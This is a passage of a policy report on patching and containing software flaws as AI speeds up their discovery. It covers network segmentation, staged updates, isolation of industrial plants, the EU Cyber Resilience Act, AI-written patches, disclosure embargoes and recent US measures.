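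Zones can be very small. In the NCSC's example, a sensor may communicate with its own controller and nothing else in the zone. This works well in a factory, where the same machines exchange the same messages every day, but is harder to maintain in an office where staff constantly adopt new programs.

Segmentation does not prevent the first break-in, and it cannot protect data on the machine the attacker has entered. It could have protected the student records that universities lost through PeopleSoft only if those records had been kept on a different machine.

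Official advice differs on how firm the divisions have to be. For BOD 23-02, CISA accepts virtual local area networks (VLANs), which divide shared equipment through software settings. ASD's ACSC (2026), the Australian Signals Directorate's cyber security centre, considers VLANs minimally effective for separating vital systems from the rest and accepts them only as an interim measure. Both positions make sense, because CISA's rule has to keep out strangers on the internet, while the Australian guidance also covers an intruder already inside who may be able to change the settings. A regulator would have to specify which attacker the division must stop, then have an inspector connect a laptop in one zone and try to reach the others.

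### Updating automatically, in stages

Automatic updates shorten the wait for staff to notice, approve and install a patch. The NCSC's May 2026 advice also recommends hot patching, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *NCSC Warns of an AI-Fuelled “Vulnerability Patch Wave”*. Hot patching avoids the downtime negotiations that held up the Australian health agency, but it works best for small changes, and larger ones may still need a restart.

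A faulty automatic update can break every machine at once unless the operator installs it in stages. Suppose an update crashes 5% of machines, chosen at random, and an operator has 1,000. Installing it everywhere breaks about 50. If the operator tries it on 10 machines first, there is only a 40% chance that at least one will crash and reveal the fault. If the operator then updates another 100, the chance that at least one of those will crash is over 99%. Stopping there limits the damage to about five or six machines. With a day between stages, a sound update still reaches all 1,000 machines within three days.

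Faulty updates rarely break machines at random. Microsoft's April 2026 update broke only domain controllers in networks with a particular setup, so a trial on 110 ordinary office computers would have missed the problem. The early stages of a rollout need to include at least one machine of every important kind, which is difficult if the operator has only one machine of that kind. Automatic updates also don't help when the software's maker has not released a patch.

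An inspector can check whether automatic updates are on, but should also check the installed versions, because a machine with updates on may have failed to install them for months.

### Looking for intruders afterwards

An operator has to look for intruders even after upgrading. CISA warned that the attackers' access in the 2025 Cisco attacks survived restarts and system upgrades. *ED 25-03* therefore ordered agencies to collect evidence and check for break-ins using CISA's tools, as well as upgrade the devices they kept. BOD 26-04 now makes forensic triage routine for some flaws.

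NCSC-NZ's *Frontier AI* (2026) advises organisations to assume that attackers will get in, because AI leaves less time to patch. That means operators need to watch for unusual behaviour all the time, not only after a flaw is announced. This monitoring can uncover an attack that began before the patch existed, but it cannot recover stolen data or prove that nobody got in, especially if the operator has deleted the logs. A regulator could test the monitoring by planting harmless traces of a simulated attack on a few machines and counting how many the operator finds.

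### Protecting a plant that cannot stop

Operators of power plants, waterworks and factories can use most of these measures, but a filter that wrongly blocks a command could stop a pump. The alternatives for such plants are meant to keep the physical process running while limiting contact with other networks.

Operators can isolate their control systems from other networks, ideally in steps planned in advance. ASD's ACSC gives the example of a fictitious electricity company that first stops employees from connecting remotely, then blocks remote access from its own offices, then cuts the links between office and control systems. If the threat grows, it disconnects less important links to other control networks and finally isolates its vital systems completely. Operators should test all vital systems together, because a partial test can miss a hidden dependency. Isolation also makes later patching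 harder, because staff have to bring updates in on memory sticks, which may carry malicious software.

A data diode is a device whose hardware lets data travel in only one direction. A plant can use one to send temperature readings to its office without leaving a path for commands to come back. NCSC cautions that a diode controls only the direction of the data, so one that points into the plant can still deliver a malicious file. Some programs also stop working if they never receive a reply.

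**Controlled remote access.** Manufacturers and contractors often need to connect to a plant's equipment remotely. The NCSC recommends routing these connections through a gateway in a separate network, where the plant can check and record what they do, and opening them only when needed. The gateway needs prompt patches, but staff can usually update it without interrupting production.

**Manual fallback** means that staff keep the process running by hand if they lose the control system or have to disconnect it. This limits the harm from an attack but doesn't make one less likely. It requires enough trained people on site, and some processes are too fast or complex to run by hand.

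Recent attacks suggest that disconnecting controllers from the internet is the most important step. *Iranian-Affiliated Cyber Actors Exploit Programmable Logic Controllers Across US Critical Infrastructure* (2026), by the FBI, CISA and partner agencies, describes attackers who disrupted internet-facing controllers, including Rockwell models, in several sectors. The agencies issued the warning in April, and their July update described the targeting as ongoing.

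### A controller that has to wait nine months

Suppose a district heating company uses a controller to run its boilers. On 5 October 2026, the maker releases a patch for a flaw that lets anyone who can reach the controller over the network replace its program. The heating season has begun, and installing the patch means stopping the boilers. The next planned shutdown is on 5 July 2027.

In this invented case, outsiders can reach the controller through a mobile modem, a permanent connection for the maker's support staff, and the office network. The company closes these routes one by one. Rockwell recommends the same first step for nearly all of its affected controllers.

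| Date | What the company does | What an attacker could still do |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 5 October 2026 | Turns the controller's physical switch to "Run", which blocks changes to its program | Send ordinary commands, such as a dangerous temperature setting |
| 6 October | Disconnects the modem | Enter through the office or the maker |
| 12 October | Opens the maker's connection only on request, through a monitored gateway | Take over the maker's computer and wait for a session |
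| 2 November | Disconnects all outside links for a day and runs the boilers by hand | Enter through the office once the links are back |
| 16 November | Replaces the office link with a data diode that only sends readings out | Infect an engineer's laptop or memory stick |
| 5 July 2027 | Checks the controller for unauthorised changes and installs the patch | Use flaws that the patch does not fix |

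Over the nine months, the maker's permanent connection would have been open for about 6,550 hours. Two two-hour sessions a month would total 36 hours, roughly 0.5% of that. The risk falls proportionally less than the connection time, because an attacker who already controls the maker's computer can wait for the next session.

During the test on 2 November, staff cannot log in at the operators' screens, because the screens check passwords with a server in the office. ASD's ACSC lists such shared login services among the dependencies that can cause an isolation plan to fail. The company installs a separate login server inside the plant before it fits the data diode, and repeats the test in December. Without the first test, it would have discovered the problem only when staff could not log in after the diode was fitted.

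By late November the company is far safer than it was in early October, but a rule that counts only installed patches would rate both months the same. Under a rule that accepts any written plan, the company would have complied on 5 October, while the modem was still connected. A good rule for this plant would require the company to disconnect the modem within hours and to prove that the other measures work.

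### Rules that do not count days to a patch

**Limits on exposure.** BOD 23-02 and BOD 26-02 already restrict what agencies may connect to the internet or keep at the edge of their networks, whether or not anyone has announced a flaw. A regulator could extend the limits on internet connections to other systems, such as industrial controllers and internal databases. SecurityWeek's *Rockwell Vulnerability Allowing Remote ICS Hacking Exploited in Attacks* found nearly 6,000 Rockwell devices exposed to the internet in March 2026, though it is unclear how many had the flaw. Operators can usually give a reason for keeping a system online, so the regulator would still have to decide which reasons are good enough.

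India's 12-hour guidance comes closest to a deadline for containing a threat, but making it binding could push a hospital to disconnect a system that doctors need. The regulator could let essential services restrict access to a system instead of disconnecting it, and use unannounced drills to measure how long that takes.

Britain's Cyber Essentials requires automatic updates where possible. The "where possible" exception is necessary for machines such as heating controllers, but operators can also use it to exempt any machine they would rather not risk updating. A stricter rule would require operators to give a written reason for each exempt machine and to install updates on the rest in stages.

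**Tested recovery.** Some rules require operators to show that they can restore a service after an attack. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act requires banks and other financial firms to test their recovery plans at least once a year. NERC's CIP-009 standard requires tests every 15 months for important power-grid systems, but a tabletop exercise, in which staff only talk through the plan, can count as a test. Such an exercise would probably not have revealed the heating company's login problem. Restoring service also would not have helped the FBI employees whose medical records ShinyHunters stole.

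CI Fortify, which CISA announced in May 2026, combines isolation and recovery by focusing on the service an operator can still deliver. Operators identify their critical customers, set targets for serving them, and prepare to run safely while isolated for weeks or months, according to TechInformed's *CISA tells critical infrastructure operators to plan for isolation*. For instance, a water utility could promise to supply a hospital with a fixed amount of water each day. The utility could then choose its own protective measures, but an inspector could verify the promise only through a realistic and possibly risky test. The programme is not binding, but in *CISA's CI Fortify Initiative Signals New Expectations for Critical Infrastructure Resilience* (2026), Crowell & Moring expects it to influence regulators' examinations, insurance disputes and lawsuits after an attack.

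### When a temporary measure becomes permanent

All these rules need exceptions, and operators may keep using an exception long after the reason for it has gone. Rockwell published its first mitigations in February 2021, five years before CISA listed the flaw as exploited. In 2024, the company again urged customers to disconnect their controllers from the internet, according to SecurityWeek. A plant that recorded "behind a firewall" as its compensating control in 2021 may since have added a modem for a contractor, which would expose the controller even though the record still looked correct.

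NCSC uses the term "self-established obsolescence" for devices that operators choose not to update. It treats segmentation around obsolete products as a temporary measure and wants a timeline for replacing them. Under NERC's patching rule, utility managers approve extensions. An outside reviewer would have less reason than they do to allow further delay.

A fixed expiry date does not suit every exception. The heating company can install its patch in July, but an owner of the Rockwell controllers would have to replace working equipment, possibly at great expense, to remove the flaw completely. Rockwell considers CIP Security, its system for encrypting and authenticating connections, a full remedy if customers deploy it properly, but some of the affected models do not support it. For those models, a regulator could let the exception continue only while the operator passes a yearly test from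 outside the control network, and review it again whenever attackers start using the flaw. An operator that fails the test would have to disconnect the controller from other networks until it has fixed the problem.

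## Can software makers and AI developers carry more of the duty?

An operator can isolate a faulty controller, but only the maker can produce a version without the flaw. Patch deadlines don't limit how long the maker takes to do so. PHP's developers took 71 days to fix a flaw that US agencies then had three days to patch. Legal duties could lead makers to release fixes sooner or ship software with fewer flaws. AI developers influence both, because their models find flaws and help repair them.

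### What EU law requires of makers

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act (CRA) sets security rules for hardware and software sold in the EU. Its reporting duties began on schedule on 11 September 2026 (NCSC Ireland, *EU Cyber Resilience Act*, 2026), and its main obligations take effect on 11 December 2027 (Cyber Exchange, *From Across the Channel*).

Under the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act*, a maker that learns that attackers are exploiting a flaw in its product must send the authorities an early warning within 24 hours and a full notification within 72 hours. The final report is due within 14 days after a fix or other corrective measure is available. The law requires the fix without delay but sets no deadline in days, so a maker that needs three months to write a patch also gets three more months to file its final report.

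The reporting duty could still help operators. In the invented file-server case, the first attack came on day 5 and CISA listed the flaw on day 10. If a customer told the maker on day 6, the early warning would be due on day 7. The CRA also requires makers to inform affected users, so operators might hear of the attacks before CISA listed the flaw. But a report filed in Europe does not start an American patch deadline, and makers can report only the attacks they know about.

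*CRA reporting obligations*, a guide by the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, notes that a customer complaint or a media report can start the maker's 24-hour reporting deadline, but that makers do not have to search their old products for exploited flaws. After support for a product ends, its maker must still report exploited flaws but no longer has to handle them. The owner of an old router may therefore learn that attackers are using a flaw in it and never receive a patch.

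Many software makers may not be ready. Greenbone's *The September 2026 CRA Deadline* (2026) cites a survey in which 66% of software producers were unfamiliar with the law. The reporting platform run by ENISA, the EU's cyber agency, was also still not live on 29 June 2026, according to cyberresilienceact.eu's *ENISA's Single Reporting Platform Was Still Not Live* (2026).

The duties that take effect in December 2027 matter more for patching. Makers will have to provide free security updates throughout a product's support period, normally at least five years, and turn on automatic updates by default where that suits the product. Where feasible, they must also keep security updates separate from new features. An update that changes only the faulty code is easier to test than one that also redesigns the program, so this rule could reduce the operator's delay as well as the maker's. Fines can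 reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

Open-source software fits this scheme less well, because the people who write it often sell nothing. According to ENISA's *CRA Single Reporting Platform Factsheet* (2026), the reporting duty also covers open-source stewards, organisations that support such projects, but only to the extent that they take part in development. ENISA's *Single Reporting Platform (SRP)* indicates that the duty starts later for stewards than for manufacturers.

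### Liability and safer code

A 2024 EU directive also extends product liability to software put on the market after 9 December 2026. A person can claim compensation if a defective program causes injury, damages property or destroys private data, and a missing security update can count as a defect. Businesses cannot use the directive to recover their own losses, and data theft alone does not count as destruction. If ShinyHunters had stolen European students' data through PeopleSoft, most of the students would probably have had no claim.

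AI may make this liability stricter in practice. In most cases a maker can defend itself by proving that nobody could have discovered the defect with the technical knowledge of the time. That defence becomes harder to prove when a thorough AI search of an operating system costs less than $20,000, as Anthropic's search of OpenBSD did.

In the United States, CISA has relied on its voluntary Secure by Design pledge, launched in May 2024. Companies that sign it commit to showing measurable progress on seven goals within a year, but they choose how to measure it. One goal is to get more customers to install patches, which makes installation partly the maker's job.

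Changing the programming language has produced better-documented results. In C and C++, a program can write past the end of the memory set aside for a piece of data, or keep using memory it has already released. Languages such as Rust block most of these errors before the program runs. Google began writing more of Android's new code in such languages and left most of the old code alone. It reported that Android's yearly number of memory flaws fell from 223 in 2019 to 85 in 2022. Their share of all Android flaws fell from 76% in 2019 to 24% in 2024. Better testing may explain part of the decline, but the strategy is practical for others to copy because they can leave most of their old code in place, where it tends to become safer as developers find and fix its flaws.

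AI-discovered flaws suggest how much safer languages could help. Anthropic (2026) lists about 95 CVEs on its disclosure dashboard, and roughly two-thirds are memory errors. That share is probably higher than in software generally, because many of the projects it scanned are written in C and memory errors often cause crashes, which a model can easily check. A safer language doesn't prevent every flaw. One of the listed memory errors is in Firecracker, Amazon's program for running virtual machines, which is written mostly in Rust. Rust also would not have prevented the invented file-server flaw, which comes from a missing check on file names.

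### When AI writes the patch

Software makers will have to repair existing code for decades, and AI can already do some of that work. The US military's research agency, DARPA, tested this in its AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025. Seven teams built systems that had to find and repair flaws without human help. DARPA reported that the systems together found 54 of 63 planted flaws and patched 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and supplied patches for 11. The systems took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch, and each task cost about $152.

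Automatic tests decided whether those patches for planted flaws worked. In a real project, somebody who knows the code must also judge whether a patch breaks anything the tests miss. Patching is slower there, as Google's AI repair system, CodeMender, shows. Google said in October 2025 that open-source projects had accepted 72 of CodeMender's fixes in six months, and that its researchers reviewed every patch before submitting it.

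Anthropic's figures show how far repair lags behind discovery. The May figures come from a post on the mailing-list site Openwall (2026), which quoted the dashboard at the time.

| Flaws in open-source projects | 22 May 2026 | 2 November 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reported to maintainers | 1,596 | 5,087 |
| Known to be patched | 97 | 629 |
| Share patched | 6% | 12% |
| Reported but not known to be patched | 1,499 | 4,458 |

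Although the share of reported flaws that had been patched doubled, the number still waiting for a patch tripled. Between the two dates, Anthropic reported about 21 flaws a day and maintainers patched about three. At that rate of patching, maintainers would need almost four years to clear the November backlog, even if Anthropic reported nothing more.

The true backlog of dangerous flaws is smaller. Anthropic may miss patches that maintainers release without announcing them. It also sent 3,225 of the 5,087 reports without an independent check, so some are false alarms. Garrity gives the example of Daniel Stenberg, who leads the data-transfer project curl. Of five findings from Mythos Preview, three were false, one was an ordinary bug, and one was a real vulnerability. Five findings are too few to estimate an error rate, and outside firms confirmed 94.2% of the findings they reviewed for Anthropic.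 Maintainers still have to investigate the false reports.

Maintainers also have to recognise reports of flaws they already know about. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) says some totals fell in November because many of the findings Anthropic had reported duplicated its other findings. Garrity found 18 flaws that maintainers had patched before Anthropic reported them. He also found that the dashboard listed 421 patched flaws while the detailed ledger listed only 202, so the exact number of patches remains uncertain.

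Companies fix flaws much faster in their own code. In May, Anthropic reported that customers had used its Opus 4.7 model to patch more than 2,100 flaws in three weeks, or about 100 a day. These flaws may have been easier to fix or less serious, but the companies also had paid staff and did not need to persuade a volunteer to accept each fix.

OpenAI's programme for open-source maintainers, Patch the Planet, tries to supply the missing labour. According to OpenAI's *Patch the Planet*, security engineers review the AI's findings before maintainers see them, then help to write patches and tests. *Introducing Patch the Planet* (2026), from OpenAI's partner, the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that the firm's engineers worked with 19 projects at the start, which had accepted 37 of their patches, with many more in progress. Engadget's *OpenAI's new Daybreak initiative will help open-source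 projects fend off bugs* reports that the engineers found hundreds of genuine bugs in the first week. Some of the 37 patches add tests or features that maintainers wanted, rather than fixing security flaws. That may be part of the programme's appeal to maintainers, who, according to Techzine's *OpenAI tackles open source vulnerabilities with Patch the Planet*, receive a great many AI-generated fixes, most of them useless.

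None of these programmes has produced a reliable acceptance rate for AI-written patches. Calculating one would require the number of patches submitted, the number maintainers merged unchanged, and the number that later needed correction.

### Why a faster patch may not arrive sooner

Anthropic warns that a flaw it counts as patched may still be open on most systems, because the count records only the maintainer's fix. Suppose AI cuts the maker's 47 days in the file-server example to seven and changes nothing else:

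| | Without AI repair | With AI repair |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Report to patch | 47 days | 7 days |
| Patch to first attack | 5 days | 5 days |
| Patch to installation | 22 days | 22 days |
| Report to installation | 69 days | 29 days |
| Open to known attacks | 17 days | 17 days |

The faster patch removes 40 days in which someone else could have found the flaw and used it as a zero-day. It doesn't protect against attackers who learn of the flaw from the patch, since the operator still needs 22 days to install it. If the maker also uses AI to fix ten times as many flaws, the operator may need longer.

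AI repair therefore helps most where the maker controls installation, as with a browser or a cloud service. Other makers can reduce the operator's work by offering security fixes for older versions and testing each patch with common configurations. Anthropic advises makers to shorten their patch cycles, make updates as easy as possible to install, and be more persistent with customers who still run vulnerable versions. More persistence would do little to get the heating company's boilers patched before July.

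### Giving defenders a head start

Anthropic and OpenAI both gave selected defenders access to their strongest security models before the public, Anthropic with Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing and OpenAI with GPT-5.5-Cyber through Daybreak. Anthropic argued in May that no company, including itself, had safeguards strong enough to prevent serious misuse of such a model. It also expected other companies to develop equally capable models soon, so it wanted the most important software repaired before attackers caught up.

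Some evidence suggests that early access works. Mozilla fixed 271 Firefox flaws, and Mosk found that firms with early access had a smaller share of their flaws exploited within a month. But a head start helps only if defenders use it in time. AISI estimated that open-weight models would catch up with Mythos Preview by November 2026. By 2 November, almost seven months after Glasswing began, maintainers had patched one in eight of the open-source flaws Anthropic had reported to them.

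Access is also unequal. Glasswing's first partners were mostly organisations that build or maintain important software. The Linux Foundation's *Introducing Project Glasswing* argues for including open-source maintainers, who have few resources but write software that hospitals and banks depend on. A rural hospital would gain less from using the model, because it can't repair flaws in other people's software. It benefits if its suppliers have access, provided they send it patches it can install. If other models find flaws just as well, as Schneier maintains, unequal access matters less, but the head start is also less valuable.

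AI developers can also block dangerous requests in the models they release. But a defender checking whether a patch is complete may ask the same question as an attacker looking for the flaw it fixed. Anthropic therefore runs a verification programme that lets approved security professionals work without some of the safeguards, though an unpaid maintainer may find it harder to get approval than an employee of a large security firm. No company's restrictions apply to an open-weight model like the one the PaperCut attacker used.

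Withholding findings is a third form of restraint. For some undisclosed findings, Anthropic publishes a hash, a string of characters that is calculated from the details but doesn't reveal them. When Anthropic later releases the details, anyone can repeat the calculation and confirm that it had already recorded the finding when it published the hash. This makes Anthropic's claims easier to check, but it doesn't help operators protect their servers.

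On 5 December 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI applied the same caution to cryptography. Their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography* says they had restricted access to weaknesses their models had found and were adding safeguards against their models helping to develop new attacks. They had also told the US government about the weaknesses, which they say pose no immediate threat to the public. Secrecy is easier to justify here than for an ordinary software flaw, because a weakness in a widely used encryption method can affect thousands of products and replacing the method may take years. But as that work continues, more people have to learn about the weakness to prepare the replacement, and somebody else becomes more likely to discover it.

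### How long should a flaw stay secret?

The usual embargo gives a maker 90 days to produce a patch before the finder publishes the flaw. Anthropic's *Coordinated vulnerability disclosure for Claude-discovered vulnerabilities* shortens this to 30 days for critical and high-severity flaws and 45 days for others, starting with flaws Anthropic reports from 1 January 2027. A maker can get another 14 days if it is making progress. If attackers are already using the flaw, the target is seven days, with a possible extension of seven more.

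A shorter embargo gives others less time to find the flaw before it is disclosed. If an attacker has a 1% chance of independently discovering it each day, the total chance is 60% over 90 days but 26% over 30. If the daily chance is 0.1%, the figures are 9% and 3%, so shortening the embargo reduces the risk much less. AI raises the daily chance, as PHP2Shell showed when three teams reported the same flaw within two weeks.

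A shorter embargo reduces this risk only if the maker finishes the patch sooner. Otherwise, attackers can learn about the flaw from its publication before anyone can patch it. If Anthropic's new limits had applied to PHP2Shell, the embargo would have ended on 10 September, or 24 September with the extension. Websites would then have faced a publicly known flaw for at least 27 days before the patch came out on 21 October. A September deadline could also have led PHP's developers to release one of the fixes that risked breaking existing websites. But Anthropic allows itself to extend the limit for exceptionally complex repairs, and would probably have done so here.

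Projects with long queues face the greater danger. Repairs of severe flaws took two weeks on average, well within 30 days, but most of the reported flaws still had no patch. If maintainers continued to repair only one in eight, strict 30-day publication would reveal hundreds or thousands of unpatched flaws. Anthropic promises to agree on a manageable pace with a project before sending it large numbers of reports. It also plans to alert an outside coordinator if a maintainer has not replied within 15 days. Whether the shorter embargo makes people safer will depend on how well Anthropic keeps to the agreed pace.

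Anthropic also plans to wait 30 days after a patch before publishing the full technical details. An operator with a 14-day deadline should have installed the patch by then. The wait offers less protection than it once did, because AI models can now build some exploits from the patch alone. It may still slow attackers with weaker tools.

Long embargoes are also risky because many people need to know the secret, including distributors, who need the patch early to package it. The PHP embargo failed in its last two days. A finder can reduce the risk by telling fewer people, but then more operators have to wait for a packaged patch after the announcement.

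### What Washington has ordered

President Trump's executive order of 2 June 2026, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security*, covers several of these ideas, mostly through voluntary cooperation. It gave CISA 30 days to issue binding directives that speed up the defence of federal systems. CISA issued BOD 26-04 eight days later, though it had been considering three-day deadlines since at least May.

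The order also called for a voluntary framework under which AI developers can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before the models go to other trusted partners. Developers and the government would choose those partners together. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models qualify, based on classified tests of their hacking abilities. The order rules out using this section to create a licensing requirement, so a developer can decline. Under another provision, CISA is to make tools, including these models where appropriate, easier to get for rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. That addresses unequal access more directly than Glasswing did, but the order provides no new money for staff to act on what the tools find.

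The order created a clearinghouse that checks reports of flaws, coordinates searches for them and helps distribute patches. The White House (2026) launched it in July as Gold Eagle and said it had already begun to receive and rank flaws. Gold Eagle coordinates repairs but does not direct companies to make them, according to SC Media's *White House launches AI-backed Gold Eagle initiative for cybersecurity vulnerability coordination* (2026).

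A clearinghouse could reduce maintainers' work by removing false and duplicate reports before they arrive. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security and has long worked on disclosure, told Cybersecurity Dive that this would be valuable if done well. But reports enter through a system run by CERT/CC, which she believes has too few analysts, so reports could wait for weeks or months. Most researchers will also continue to write directly to makers. The Linux Foundation, Chainguard, and IBM with Red Hat have each launched an AI-driven alternative, and *AI-Driven Vulnerability Sharing* (2026) describes state initiatives as well. Unless these groups compare their reports, a maintainer may receive reports of the same flaw from several of them.

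Moussouris also warns that a central store of unpatched flaws is a "juicy target" for attackers. The clearinghouse can limit the damage from a breach by deleting details once a maker has them, but it needs to keep enough information to recognise duplicates.

Alex Stamos, security chief at the coding-security firm Corridor, sees no need for Gold Eagle and would rather restore CISA's staff and partnerships. The case for Gold Eagle is strongest when it comes to helping operators decide which patch to install first and what to do if they can't install it. Dan Lorenc of Chainguard called that a really important role for government, although his company runs one of the competing schemes.

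Senator Mark Warner introduced the Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act on the day CISA issued BOD 26-04. The bill would require CISA to update the security plans for all 16 critical infrastructure sectors within nine months of enactment and every two years after that. Some of these plans are more than a decade old, according to *Warner Introduces Bill to Update Our Country's Cybersecurity Plans* (Office of Sen. Mark Warner, 2026). The announced provisions set no deadline for operators to patch flaws or for makers to repair them. An updated plan could still help by identifying, for example, which water-treatment controllers cannot be patched within the three-day limit and what their operators should do instead.

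Warner's Secure AI Development Act, which he announced on 21 July, goes further on AI developers. It would require secure testing of the most advanced models before deployment and modernise how the government identifies and discloses AI-related flaws, according to the Office of Sen. Mark Warner's *Warner Rolls Out Comprehensive AI Legislative Agenda* (2026). Neither bill appears to have become law by early December 2026. For now, US operators of critical infrastructure depend largely on their contracts with software makers, and on the makers' goodwill, for timely patches. Makers that sell in the EU have until December 2027 to meet the CRA's main obligations.
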